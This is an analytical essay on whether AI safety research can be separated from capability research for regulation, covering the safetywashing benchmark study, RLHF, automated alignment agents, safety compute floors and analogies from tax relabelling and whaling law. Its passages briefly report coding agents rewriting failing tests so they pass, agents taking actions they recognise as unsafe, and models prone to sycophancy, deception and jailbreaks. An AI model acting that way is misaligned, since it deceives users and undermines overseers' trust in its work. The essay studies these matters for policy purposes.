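They began with 12 capability benchmarks covering mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and similar subjects, and collected scores for 26 chat models. (A parallel analysis of 27 base models, which have had no training as assistants, gave similar results.) To reduce the 12 scores to one number per model, they put every benchmark on a common scale and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores along which the models differ most. If zᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j, and wⱼ is the weight the analysis gives that benchmark, then

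capabilities score of model i = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

This single number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation among the chat models, because a model that is good at medical questions is usually good at logic puzzles too.

They then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer, and compared that ranking with the ranking by capabilities score. They used Spearman correlation, which is 100 per cent if the two orders are identical, zero if they are unrelated, and −100 per cent if one reverses the other. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40 per cent as low.

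| What the test is about | Correlation with the capabilities score, chat models |
|---|---|
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench 78.7%, Chatbot Arena 62.1% |
| Questions for experiments on supervising stronger AI | QuALITY 88.8%, GPQA 77.7% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA 81.2% |
| Recognising what is ethical | ETHICS 82.2% |
| Withstanding older kinds of misleading text | ANLI 81.5%, AdvGLUE 65.5%, AdvGLUE++ 45.8% |
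| Avoiding social bias | Discrim-Eval 33.2%, CrowS-Pairs 28.5%, BBQ (ambiguous questions) −37.3% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards | three attacks, −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI −49.9% |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP, three subjects, −81.1% to −87.5% |

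Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of safety benchmarks largely track general capability and training compute, so a developer could expect better results on them from training a larger model, without working on safety. GPQA's creators, for example, offered it for experiments in scalable oversight, which is research on how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. But Epoch AI used the benchmark's hardest questions to show how much more capable o1 was than GPT-4o.

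The name of a research area was a poor guide to whether more capable models would score better on its tests. ANLI and the jailbreak tests both measure whether a model can withstand text designed to fool it, so an official sorting projects by subject would group them together. But more capable models did much better on ANLI and, if anything, slightly worse on the jailbreak tests.

Even two measures of the same property can differ. A model is well calibrated if it is right 90 per cent of the time when it claims to be 90 per cent sure. One common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with plain accuracy across language models, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had only 20.1 per cent. The algebra explains why. If p is how often a model is right at a given level of confidence, then

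Brier score = squared calibration error + average of p(1 − p)

and lower is better. Take one model that is always 90 per cent sure and right 90 per cent of the time, and another that is always 60 per cent sure and right 60 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The first model wins because it knows more.

### What a correlation can and can't settle

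A high correlation means that a better score is weak evidence of any special effort on safety, but the property can still be important. A model that repeats a medical myth to a nurse can do harm, and it is good news if larger models do this less. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to leave such problems to scaling and work on the ones that will persist. This is sensible advice for spending a research budget, but it assumes that the trend will continue in later models and that the improvement will arrive before the harm.

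A low correlation is harder to interpret because, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, a test that produced random scores would have one too. Their sample is also small. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 33 per cent among 26 independent models is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about −7 to 64 per cent, and models from the same developer are not independent. The high correlations in the table are fairly secure, but the distinction between low and moderate ones is uncertain.

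The negative results are of two kinds. The more capable chat models were more inclined to echo a user's opinion, which is a finding about how models behave. The figures for weapons knowledge follow almost directly from the scoring. WMDP is a set of exam questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, and Ren and colleagues counted correct answers as unsafe. If they had counted them as successes, the biology figure would have been +87.5 per cent instead of −87.5, and the benchmark would have resembled any other science exam.

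The largest gap between these results and a workable rule is that the results classify benchmarks, while a rule would have to classify research projects. Ren and colleagues compared different models, whereas a project usually changes one. A researcher who corrects a single model's overconfidence will improve its Brier score without making it more accurate, even though accuracy explains nearly all the difference in Brier scores between models. That project would be safety research, although scores on its benchmark mostly track capability. Conversely, a team could improve a score that has little to do with capability by a method that happens to make the model much more capable.

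One could therefore test each new method on a fixed model. Ren and colleagues accept that this can isolate a method's effect on safety, but they doubt that researchers would keep to it as a convention. Early researchers working on making image classifiers robust to corrupted pictures used measures that controlled for capability, but later researchers gradually returned to measures that did not. A regulator could enforce the test, but it would have to examine each project.

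### Later measurements

The largest test since then, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), broadly supports the finding. It ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated with capability, positively or negatively, more strongly than with one another. If benchmarks measured what they are labelled as measuring, two tests of bias should agree with each other more than either agrees with a test of reasoning. The pattern held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

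Tests of refusal and over-refusal were the main exception. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, and neither tendency simply reflected general capability. Some of what people call safety can therefore be measured separately from capability, though a developer could raise either score just by making a model more or less cautious.

Desai and colleagues also examined BBQ, often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly, and the models' accuracy on BBQ matched their results on reasoning tests more closely than their results on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had found that BBQ's ambiguous questions,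 taken alone, had a mildly negative correlation with capability, while the questions with clear answers had a strongly positive one (76.8 per cent). Whether a benchmark appears to measure safety or capability may therefore depend on which part of it a researcher uses, and on which models.

Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks in which another AI model grades free-form answers resembled each other more than benchmarks on the same subject did, so a measured link between a safety test and a capability test may partly reflect a shared format.

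Results from small samples can also be unreliable. Wang, Han and Shang (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied four benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. Two of the benchmarks appeared negatively correlated among seven models (−0.64), but the correlation was +0.02 among 18. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues detected no link between any of the three widely run safety scores and success at ordinary agent tasks. This is mild evidence that agents' safety is separate from their competence, but with so few models they could easily have missed a modest link.

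The survey *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more without being prompted to. It also describes agents that recognise an action as unsafe and take it anyway. Ren and colleagues had tentatively made a similar distinction between knowing what is ethical, which improved with capability, and acting on it, which did not.

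The general finding has held up well, but the classification of particular benchmarks has changed. A regulator could use the finding to challenge a company that presents a higher Chatbot Arena rating as safety research, but could not safely write a permanent list of true safety benchmarks into a rule.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The most disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that began as alignment research, meaning work to make AI systems do what people intend. In RLHF, people repeatedly pick the better of two answers from a model. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the first model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly.

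Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He saw it as a first step towards supervising systems whose actions people would struggle to judge. Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use feedback from real people from the start instead of simulating it. In late 2022 OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within about two months and set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

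Christiano defended the work early the next year in a post called *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have built the simple solution and seen where it fails, and that more ambitious proposals use the same components. He thought the commercial effect was small, because training a model to imitate good human answers works nearly as well and because companies would have developed RLHF anyway. He also argued that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt when they found out what it could do. He guessed that his own work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

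A critic who had argued with him about this for years replied in the comments that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and the much less popular GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion in extra AI investment and credited most of that to RLHF. He thought imitation was a poor substitute because companies had struggled to stop earlier chatbots from saying offensive things, and feedback gave them finer control. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began insulting its users a few weeks later, he took it as confirmation, relying on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF.

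Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was trained as a conversational assistant, was released in a form that made it much easier for more people to use, and reached a public that had not noticed how good the underlying models already were. He and the critic disagreed less than it had seemed, because the critic put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Ten billion dollars is 2 to 5 per cent of that, and Christiano thought an increase of this size might speed up advanced AI by a week or two. The critic thought the $10 billion did several times more harm than the average AI investment, because much of it went to companies aiming directly at human-level AI.

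Another objection in the same discussion is that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, then Christiano's work on it did no good either. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters. This is right, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit, so the argument that RLHF was inevitable doesn't much support either side. The two sides still disagree about how much alignment researchers and the industry each gained from having RLHF early, and nobody has measured either gain.

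RLHF would probably have passed a test for side effects on capability. In 2022 OpenAI published results for InstructGPT, an earlier model trained with RLHF. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the training lowered scores on several standard benchmarks, including HellaSwag, one of the 12 in Ren and colleagues' capabilities score, and OpenAI had to modify the method to limit the losses. An inspector watching those benchmarks would have recorded a safety technique that slightly reduced capability. RLHF affected the pace of AI mainly through its popularity with customers, which no capability benchmark measures.

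### Looking inside models and testing for danger

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. It is clearly useful for safety, because an auditor might use it to find a hidden aim that the model's behaviour doesn't reveal. But Ngo (2024), in *Defining alignment research*, points out that the same understanding can help developers get more capable behaviour out of a model, for example by strengthening or weakening particular patterns of internal activity while it runs. He also expects most research on why training algorithms work to be useful mainly for designing better ones. A project that only sets out to understand a model therefore doesn't clearly belong to either safety or capability research, and its sponsors may not know where the results will lead.

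Evaluating dangerous capabilities can aid capability research, even though it looks like the clearest case of safety research because running a test leaves the model unchanged. To find out the worst a model could do, an evaluator has to give it good tools, a large inference budget and perhaps extra training, or the test will understate the danger. Methods that bring out a model's full ability to find security flaws would also be useful to a product team. Similarly, a developer who wants a model that is better at biology could train it against a biology exam written to detect danger. An exemption could sensibly cover running the evaluation but not any new technique that comes out of it.

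### When AI systems do the safety research

In 2026 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere showed that AI agents could do some alignment research themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. The task was to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weak one. They scored success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

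PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best score − teacher's score)

where the best score is what the same student reaches when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the best score is 80 per cent, a student that reaches 70 per cent has a PGR of 0.5.

The task was to judge which of two chat replies people would prefer, which is also what a reward model does in RLHF. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and scored 0.23. The agents scored 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But when the team tried one of the best methods on a large model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was within the noise.

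This is alignment research in its purpose, because developers will need a way to train systems whose work they can't check, but it is also capability research in that its success is measured by how much better a model performs. One of the agents' most successful methods even borrowed from interpretability, searching the strong model's internal activity for a pattern that tracked the truth and using that pattern to choose training examples.

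Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose a task that looks more like pure safety work. Their agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train small models out of ten faults, such as deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip. The best methods reduced all ten faults on tests the agents had never seen. The agents also beat the best human idea on each of the seven faults for which human researchers submitted ideas. The comparison was uneven, because the humans had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

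The agents had to avoid damaging the models' abilities, so Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's score in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They did not reject methods for raising those scores, since they had no reason to. A restraint rule would need to check for such gains, and the same tests would show them as readily as losses.

But checking the methods would not cover the researchers, which are themselves AI models. Wen and colleagues note that agents like theirs get better at research as models improve at planning and analysing experiments. If safety work depends on such agents, a company can argue that it needs a more capable model to make the next one safe. The argument isn't a pretext, but it would justify almost any advance. The same procedure could also automate capability research. Agents propose a method, train a model,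 read the score and try again, so a company would only have to replace the safety tests with capability tests.

The strength of this argument depends on whether an older or weaker model would be good enough. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early, only partly aligned version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had found a set of some 2,400 training examples that brought the early version's score on an automated behavioural audit to 65 per cent, against 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This gives some support to an age limit without an exemption. However, Sonnet 5 was working directly to raise the audit score, and it was only slightly less capable than Opus 4.8, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a model nine months behind could do.

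It also leaves out the alignment problems that nobody knows how to score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research consists of such problems, and that agents working on them could produce convincing results with errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. Chen and colleagues accept that their findings may not extend to these problems. They also worry that safety will improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. Agents could then speed up both kinds of research while safety falls further behind.

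### Could a rule rest on the distinction?

Ren and colleagues think it could, if measurement replaces intuition. They want AI safety to mean research goals that are "empirically separable" from general gains in capability. To turn this into a rule, an inspector could compare the same model with and without a new technique. Let ΔS be the change in its safety score, ΔC the change in its capabilities score, and ε the largest gain in capability that the rule tolerates. The project would be exempt if

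ΔS > 0 and ΔC ≤ ε.

This would stop a company from passing off a larger model as safety research, since the comparison holds the model fixed. It would be less useful for deciding which projects may begin, because neither change is known until the team has done the work. It also measures only the capabilities somebody thought to test, and RLHF shows how much that can miss. It would favour safety research that quickly produces a numerical result over work on the problems that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

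Ngo doubts that anyone can sort research by its effects, because good research often combines ideas from several fields in ways that only become clear along the way, and researchers who disagree about the dangers also disagree about which effects are good. He would sort it by what it studies. Research is closer to alignment the more it focuses on a model's worst behaviour rather than its average behaviour, and the more it tries to understand the model's thinking rather than just make it work. Making models bigger is at one end of his scale, the mathematical theory of agents is near the other, and RLHF is in between. He thinks most AI research is neither alignment nor capability research, because it improves performance on some narrow task.

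An official could apply this scheme before a project starts, an advantage over measuring results. But Ngo calls the placement of each field subjective, and a rule would need a cut-off somewhere on the scale. Even research at the far end of the scale may advance capabilities. Ngo mentions that MIRI kept its work on the theory of agents secret because of this concern.

Others think the line is blurred from the start. *Alignment and capabilities*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people often define alignment as getting a system to do what its user intends. Users of a chess program intend it to win, so a stronger program is also a better aligned one. The question's other example is debate, a safety technique that also raised accuracy at classifying images. This example is weaker than it sounds, because the 2018 experiment produced a better way to supervise programs that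 had more information than their judge, not a better image classifier. Two programs that could see a whole handwritten digit argued over it before a judge that saw only a few pixels. The judge became more accurate because the debaters picked out the informative pixels.

If the difference is one of degree, a rule could still use it, as tax law uses income, but nobody has a comparable unit for measuring it. People also care about how research is labelled for reasons that have little to do with risk. TW123, a contributor to the same forum, suspects that people arguing about alignment and capabilities often really want to know whether somebody is a good person for doing the research. It would be better for an official to ask which risks a project raises and which it lowers, but answering that for every project would mean returning to case-by-case judgement.

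Some rules do not need to distinguish safety research from capability research. Applying an age limit with no exemptions requires only the date on which a model finished training, and applying a compute ceiling requires only a count of FLOP. But these rules also hold back good safety research, including the Wednesday search for deceptive training data. To reduce this harm, a legislature could exempt a few activities that an inspector can recognise without judging whether the whole project serves safety, such as running a set test on a finished model. A compute floor does require the distinction, because if a company must use 25 per cent of its compute for safety research, somebody has to decide what counts towards the 25 per cent.

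## How does capability work come to be counted as safety work?

The company makes the first decision about what counts as safety work, because its own staff fill in the log. Coding agents sometimes cheat by rewriting a failing test so that it passes, instead of fixing the program. Suppose a team trains an agent to stop doing this. Most people would call the project safety research, because an agent that cheats is deceiving its user. But customers have also complained that the agent's code doesn't work, and the company would have fixed that without any rule. If a compute floor requires the company to show a certain amount of safety research, a manager can log the whole project as safety without writing anything false.

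Suppose the company uses 5 per cent of its compute for research that is purely about safety and 20 per cent for mixed projects like this one. A legislature then requires that at least 25 per cent go to safety research. The company can comply immediately by logging the mixed projects as safety research, without changing how it uses its compute.

This works because the rule rewards a label that the company chooses, and the company knows more about the project than any inspector. AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and thinks a regulator would find it very difficult to separate the two. To show that the coding project added nothing, an inspector would have to establish what the company would have done without the rule, which isn't recorded in any log.

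Capability work can be counted as safety work for different reasons, which call for different remedies. A manager may deliberately mislabel a project, knowing that its purpose is to raise benchmark scores. Other people will usually know too, so penalties and whistleblower protections can deter this. These measures do little about motivated reasoning, where a researcher who wants to work on the newest model sincerely comes to believe that the work is mainly about safety. Nobody on the team thinks there is anything to report, so someone with no stake in how the project is classified has to review it.

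Compute used for safety research can also advance capability without anyone mislabelling the work. A team may describe its research accurately and still find that the result makes models more capable, as happened with RLHF. A regulator can only estimate the gain and allow for it.

### Safetywashing

In 2022 two forum posts by people worried about AI risk, written separately, proposed the word "safetywashing" for some of the ways capability work comes to be counted as safety work. They modeled it on greenwashing, in which a company presents itself as kinder to the environment than it is. One post began with the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on a two-acre butterfly preserve in California and many millions on television advertisements about it. The writer predicted that as AI alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would present their projects as alignment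 work. The post's example was a new company that planned to train models to operate every program with a suitable interface, and called this the safest path to general intelligence. The writer guessed that the project would do harm, but admitted to knowing about it only from the company's website.

The other post described quieter methods. A company might adopt whichever theory of safety suited it, or set up a safety team, publicise it and give it little power. Some people would then join a harmful company believing they were helping. A reader remembered hearing the word "safetywashing" among AI ethics researchers in 2018, so the posts probably spread it rather than coined it. Ren and colleagues later used it in the title of their study of safety benchmarks.

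Several readers objected. One argued that the right way to make AI safe is unknown, unlike a company's carbon emissions, which anybody can look up, so the word could be used to attack people with a different theory of safety. A researcher who finds the arguments about human extinction weak might work on preventing mistakes by medical AI, and could fairly call that safety research. The post's writer agreed about the danger but doubted that the right approach to climate or animal welfare was as clear as the reader implied. Both liked "existential safety" as a name for the narrower kind of work.

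A compute floor would turn this disagreement over the meaning of "safety" into a legal dispute. The legislature would have to define the word, and each company would have a reason to lobby for the definition closest to what it already does. Another reader, who had written a report on the Fair Trade movement, said that its standards weakened and lax certification schemes multiplied once major companies became involved. The reader offered this only as weak evidence about AI, which seems right.

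People replying also argued about a remedy, a questionnaire that one research group had designed for authors who claim that their paper reduces the risk of catastrophe from AI. Authors must explain how the paper does so and give evidence that they are not merely advancing capability. A critic compared it to the ethics forms that psychology students fill in just before a deadline, and thought almost any AI paper could find some remote way it helped. The critic had spent two years building a forecasting platform before deciding that the work did not matter for alignment. A member of the group replied that researchers already make such claims in conversation, where they can adjust them to the listener, and that a written claim at least gives critics something definite to attack. He wanted the form required only for papers that claim to be about safety or seek safety funding, so that other researchers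 would have no reason to start making such claims.

That restriction would not help with a compute floor, because the law would make every frontier company claim to do safety research. The defence of the questionnaire does apply, but only if outsiders can read what the company wrote.

### Chinese firms and the research tax cut

Tax authorities have dealt with relabelling for decades, because many governments subsidise research and companies can often describe ordinary spending as research. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) estimated how much relabelling occurred under one Chinese programme.

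From 2008, China's standard corporate income tax rate was 25 per cent, but firms that qualified as high-tech paid 15 per cent. To qualify, a firm had to spend a minimum share of its sales on research and development: 6 per cent if its sales were below 50 million yuan, 4 per cent if they were between 50 million and 200 million, and 3 per cent if they were higher. Reaching the minimum reduced the tax on all of a firm's profits, so a firm just below it had a strong reason to report more of its spending as research.

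The economists had tax records for about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011. An unusual number of firms reported research spending at or just above the tax-cut threshold for their size, but firms did not cluster at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned firms, which had their own low tax rates until the reform, began to cluster only after it. The tax cut was clearly changing what firms reported, but some of them might have been doing more research.

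Chinese accounts put research under administrative expenses, together with office salaries, travel and equipment. A firm would have trouble inventing an expense, because the tax authority has records of invoices from the firm's business partners, but it could much more easily relabel another administrative expense as research. Firms' other administrative expenses dropped just where their reported research reached the threshold, as they would if firms were relabelling them. Among large firms the drop was 0.8 per cent of sales, about a quarter of the 3 per cent they needed to report as research.

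Firms that crossed the line differed in other ways from firms that didn't, so the drop alone could not give a reliable figure for relabelling. The economists therefore built a model in which each firm chooses how much real research to do and how much to relabel. If δ is the relabelled share of the research a firm reports, the expected cost of relabelling, per yuan reported, is

(exp(ηδ) − 1) ÷ η

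where η determines how steeply the cost rises. They estimated η at around 6. The cost of relabelling one more yuan then grows as exp(6δ), so it is about 11 times higher for a firm that has relabelled half of its reported research than for one that has relabelled a tenth. Small exaggerations are cheap and large ones are expensive.

On this estimate, relabelling made up 24.2 per cent of reported research on average. The share was 4.3 per cent for the firm at the tenth percentile and 42.3 per cent for the firm at the ninetieth, and firms with poor research opportunities relabelled more. The programme also increased real research, by 16.4 per cent at the median participating firm. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the drop in other expenses might reflect better bookkeeping or a genuine shift of resources. Treating a quarter of the drop as genuine barely changed their other estimates.

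There are reasons to expect more relabelling than this under a safety compute floor. An honest person could log the coding project as either safety or capability work, whereas an office manager's travel is plainly not research. The Chinese programme was also voluntary. Among large firms that could have raised their spending to the line, between 50 and 64 per cent did not, often because they would have struggled to meet the programme's other conditions. A compulsory floor would cover every frontier company, however few worthwhile safety projects it had. Relabelling also depends on the size of the reward. In the economists' simulations, with the line at 6 per cent, cutting the special tax rate from 21 to 10 per cent raised the relabelled share by almost ten percentage points.

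Chen and colleagues found that concentrating inspections on a few claimants makes it more costly for firms to relabel other spending as research. Where relabelling is common, a tax cut only for firms whose research spending passes a threshold can therefore produce real research at a lower cost than a credit open to every firm. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so auditors could examine each one closely.

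The economists' method of detecting relabelling would be hard to reuse. They could estimate the average amount without knowing which firms had done it, because they had thousands of firms to compare. An auditor with only five companies could not do that, but could still look for the same shift between categories in a single company's records. If compute logged as safety research rises to 25 per cent in the month the floor takes effect, and compute logged as product reliability falls by the same amount, the auditor should examine those projects first.

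### Whaling for purposes of research

Statistics can't show whether a particular project is genuine. An international court had to decide whether a Japanese whaling programme was genuine research, under a treaty that allowed governments to let their nationals kill whales "for purposes of scientific research".

The International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. Japan objected, withdrew its objection in 1986, and began a research programme in the Antarctic the following season. A second programme, JARPA II, started in 2005 with an annual target of 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. The whaling treaty permitted the sale of the meat. Australia took Japan to court in 2010, arguing that JARPA II was not whaling for research.

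In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice read the treaty's phrase as requiring both that the programme involve scientific research and that the killing be for the purposes of that research. To apply the second requirement, the court asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. It declined to define scientific research or to rule on whether the objectives were important. It also set aside individual officials' intentions, since governments often pursue several aims at once. Japan could have other motives and could fund research by selling the meat, but the research objectives alone had to justify the number of whales killed.

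The judges looked at how Japan had chosen its sample sizes, how many whales it had killed, whether it had considered other methods, and what it had published. The minke target was about double that of the first programme, although the two programmes had similar aims. By Japan's own calculations, the targets for the other two species were too small to provide the information it wanted. The annual catch of minke whales fell from 853 in the first season to 103 in 2012–13, yet Japan changed neither the objectives nor the target, and said it could still get meaningful results. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, it could point to two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which addressed the programme's objectives. The court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales by making more use of non-lethal methods.

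The court held, by twelve votes to four, that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke them. In *Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf*, Yusuf thought it a serious flaw to call the activities scientific research and then deny that the permits were for purposes of research. He also thought that reviewing a research plan was a job for the Whaling Commission's scientists. The first objection is unconvincing because a programme can do real research and still kill more whales than the research needs. The second is stronger, although the judges tried to avoid scientific questions by asking only whether Japan could justify its choices. A scientist quoted in the Australian Antarctic Program's *The laws of whaling* says Japan could not defend a catch of up to 850 minke whales.

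An auditor could put the same question to an AI company. Suppose the company logs a very large training run as a study of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The auditor could ask whether the study alone justifies a run of that size, which doesn't require defining safety research or guessing at anyone's motives. The auditor could also ask whether the team considered a run a tenth as large, wrote down beforehand what it hoped to learn, and has reported what it found. A company that had added a safety study to a run it wanted anyway would find these questions hard to answer.

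The test works less well when the safety result and the capability gain are the same thing. Past a certain number, killing more whales gave Japan more meat but taught it little more, so the surplus was visible. In the coding project, any improvement in the agent's honesty about its tests also improves the product. The safety objective could justify all the compute the project used, and the company would still have a more capable agent. Researchers also need the largest models to study many safety questions, so a company will often have a good reason for an expensive experiment.

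Another problem is that the judgment came more than eight years after JARPA II began, and several of the court's findings depended on comparing many seasons of catches with the plan. An AI auditor would have to decide within weeks, before much of a record existed. The ruling also did not end Japan's whaling. In late 2015 Japan started a redesigned research programme with an annual target of 333 minke whales, and in 2019 it left the Whaling Commission and resumed commercial whaling openly.

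### The 25 per cent floor

AI Futures Project would enforce its safety floor by making companies publish the research they count towards it, so that nobody has to classify the research as safety or capability work. It credits the idea to Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. Companies could also meet the floor by donating compute to outside non-profit organisations. A company that uses 70 per cent of its compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety would have 5 per cent left for capability research, including training new models.

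In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi likes the idea of a minimum allocation for safety but sees "obvious problems pinning down what that means". The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, suggests that once automated AI research passes a danger threshold, governments should give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest work to spreading existing AI more widely, or to research that makes further automation safer. A company that chose the safety research would also have a reason to relabel capability work as safety work.

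The amount at stake is easy to work out. Let K be the share of compute left for capability research, S the share that goes to safety, and x the fraction of the safety compute that advances capability as much as ordinary capability research would. The company's effective capability share is then

K + xS

AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research, which uses 25 per cent of the company's compute, also advances capability as much as using another 5 per cent for capability research would. The effective share for capability research is therefore 5 + 5 = 10 per cent, twice what the rule appears to allow.

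| Fraction of safety compute that advances capability | Effective capability share of all compute |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| One fifth | 10% |
| One half | 17.5% |
| All | 30% |

When the effective capability share reaches 30 per cent, the safety floor has no effect, and only the requirement to serve customers is slowing the company down. The share climbs so steeply because the safety allocation is five times the capability allocation. Relabelling therefore matters most under the strictest rules, which allow the least capability research. If the company had 30 per cent for capability research and 25 for safety, the same leak of one fifth would raise its effective capability share only from 30 to 35 per cent.

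AI Futures Project assumed the one-fifth share for its forecasts, and nobody has measured it. Doubling the effective share would not necessarily make capability advance twice as fast, because progress also depends on ideas, data and staff, and extra compute may bring diminishing returns.

### What publication does to the incentive

Under the proposal, auditors would check that the company had published the work it did with its safety compute, which is much easier than checking whether the work was about safety. The company could still use that compute for capability research, but it would pay for all of the compute and share the benefit with every competitor that read the results.

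Suppose a team expects to find a better training method by spending $100 million on compute. If the company could keep the method secret, it would gain $300 million, mostly by taking customers from its rivals. Once the rivals have the code, they improve their models too, and perhaps $40 million of the gain remains, which would not normally justify the spending.

Under a compulsory floor, though, the company has to use the $100 million of compute on published research of some kind, so it must choose between a training method worth $40 million to it and a safety study that may be worth less. Publication greatly reduces the reward for relabelling, but AI Futures Project goes a little too far in suggesting that it may remove the incentive. A company still gains from having a method a few weeks before anyone else, or from a method that works best with data only it has. It would probably keep its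 most valuable ideas for the private 5 per cent and be tempted to use the published 25 per cent for the others.

Publication should also help with motivated reasoning, because outside readers don't share the team's wish to believe that its work is about safety, and they would be able to examine the code and results. They would easily spot a flagrant case, such as a paper about a large training run that adds a paragraph about safety at the end.

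Unintended capability gains from genuine safety research raise a different problem, because publication spreads them. If a safety study finds a cheaper way to train models, publishing it gives the method to every competitor, including those abroad. AI Futures Project is uneasy about this, and finds it less attractive for the United States to share its methods alone than under an international agreement. Its domestic proposal therefore limits the publication requirement to safety research, while its international plan would make all AI research public. How much the United States would lose by publishing depends partly on whether Chinese companies would steal the methods anyway.

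Publishing everything would also make some safety research less useful. A company that must release all the code behind an experiment won't want to use its production code, since that would reveal how its best models work. Researchers might then study an older or simplified system and learn less about those models. Some safety research also shouldn't be published in full, such as a detailed account of how a model could help somebody make a pathogen.

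The AI Futures Project proposes starting with a floor of about 5 per cent, low enough to be tolerable even if companies spent all of it on capability. Companies would publish all their results, and all their code apart from exceptions approved in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers who wanted to withhold more could appeal to outside auditors, who would have the complete records and be instructed to make sure that any capability progress was disclosed. Once the arrangement seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress, the government would raise the floor to about 25 per cent.

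Suppose the 70 per cent requirement to serve customers were already in force. A 5 per cent safety floor would leave the company 25 per cent of its compute for capability research, so its actual capability share would be between 25 and 30 per cent, depending on how it used the safety compute. With a 25 per cent floor, that share could be anywhere from 5 to 30 per cent. Starting with a low floor is safe because little depends on companies' honesty, but this also makes it a poor test of their honesty. A company that already used 5 per cent of its compute for safety would not need to relabel anything. The Chinese estimates support this, since small exaggerations cost firms little and firms relabelled more when the reward was larger. AI Futures Project also suggests pilots with floors of up to 20 per cent, which would be more informative.

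The appeals would bring back some of the judgement that publication was supposed to avoid. To make sure that capability progress is published, an auditor has to recognise it, and a company that wanted to hide some would put it in the code it asked to withhold. This is still less work than sorting every project, because the auditor reviews only what a company asks to withhold.

### Leaving it to auditors

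AI Futures Project thinks publication is probably the best approach but describes a second as competitive. In the second, companies would keep their safety research private, and auditors would check that the compute was going to safety research. The auditors would also estimate how much a company would gain by using capability insights from that research in its frontier models, and the government would adjust the floor based on that estimate.

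Safety researchers could then work on the company's real systems without giving its methods away. The estimates would also include capability gains that the team did not intend. However, to produce them, auditors would have to predict how much an insight would improve the capability of a model the company has not yet trained, and the company would know more about that than they would.

Adjusting the safety floor can also achieve only so much. If companies must use 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers, and divide the remaining 30 between safety and capability, then K = 30 − S and the effective capability share is

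(30 − S) + xS = 30 − (1 − x)S

When x is a fifth, a safety floor of 25 per cent reduces the effective share to 10 per cent. If the auditors find that x is a half, the effective share is 15 per cent even if all 30 per cent goes to safety. To get it back to 10, the government would have to make companies use more compute to serve customers, or get them to choose safety projects with fewer side effects. A company paid for reducing side effects would have a new reason to persuade the auditors that its side effects were small.

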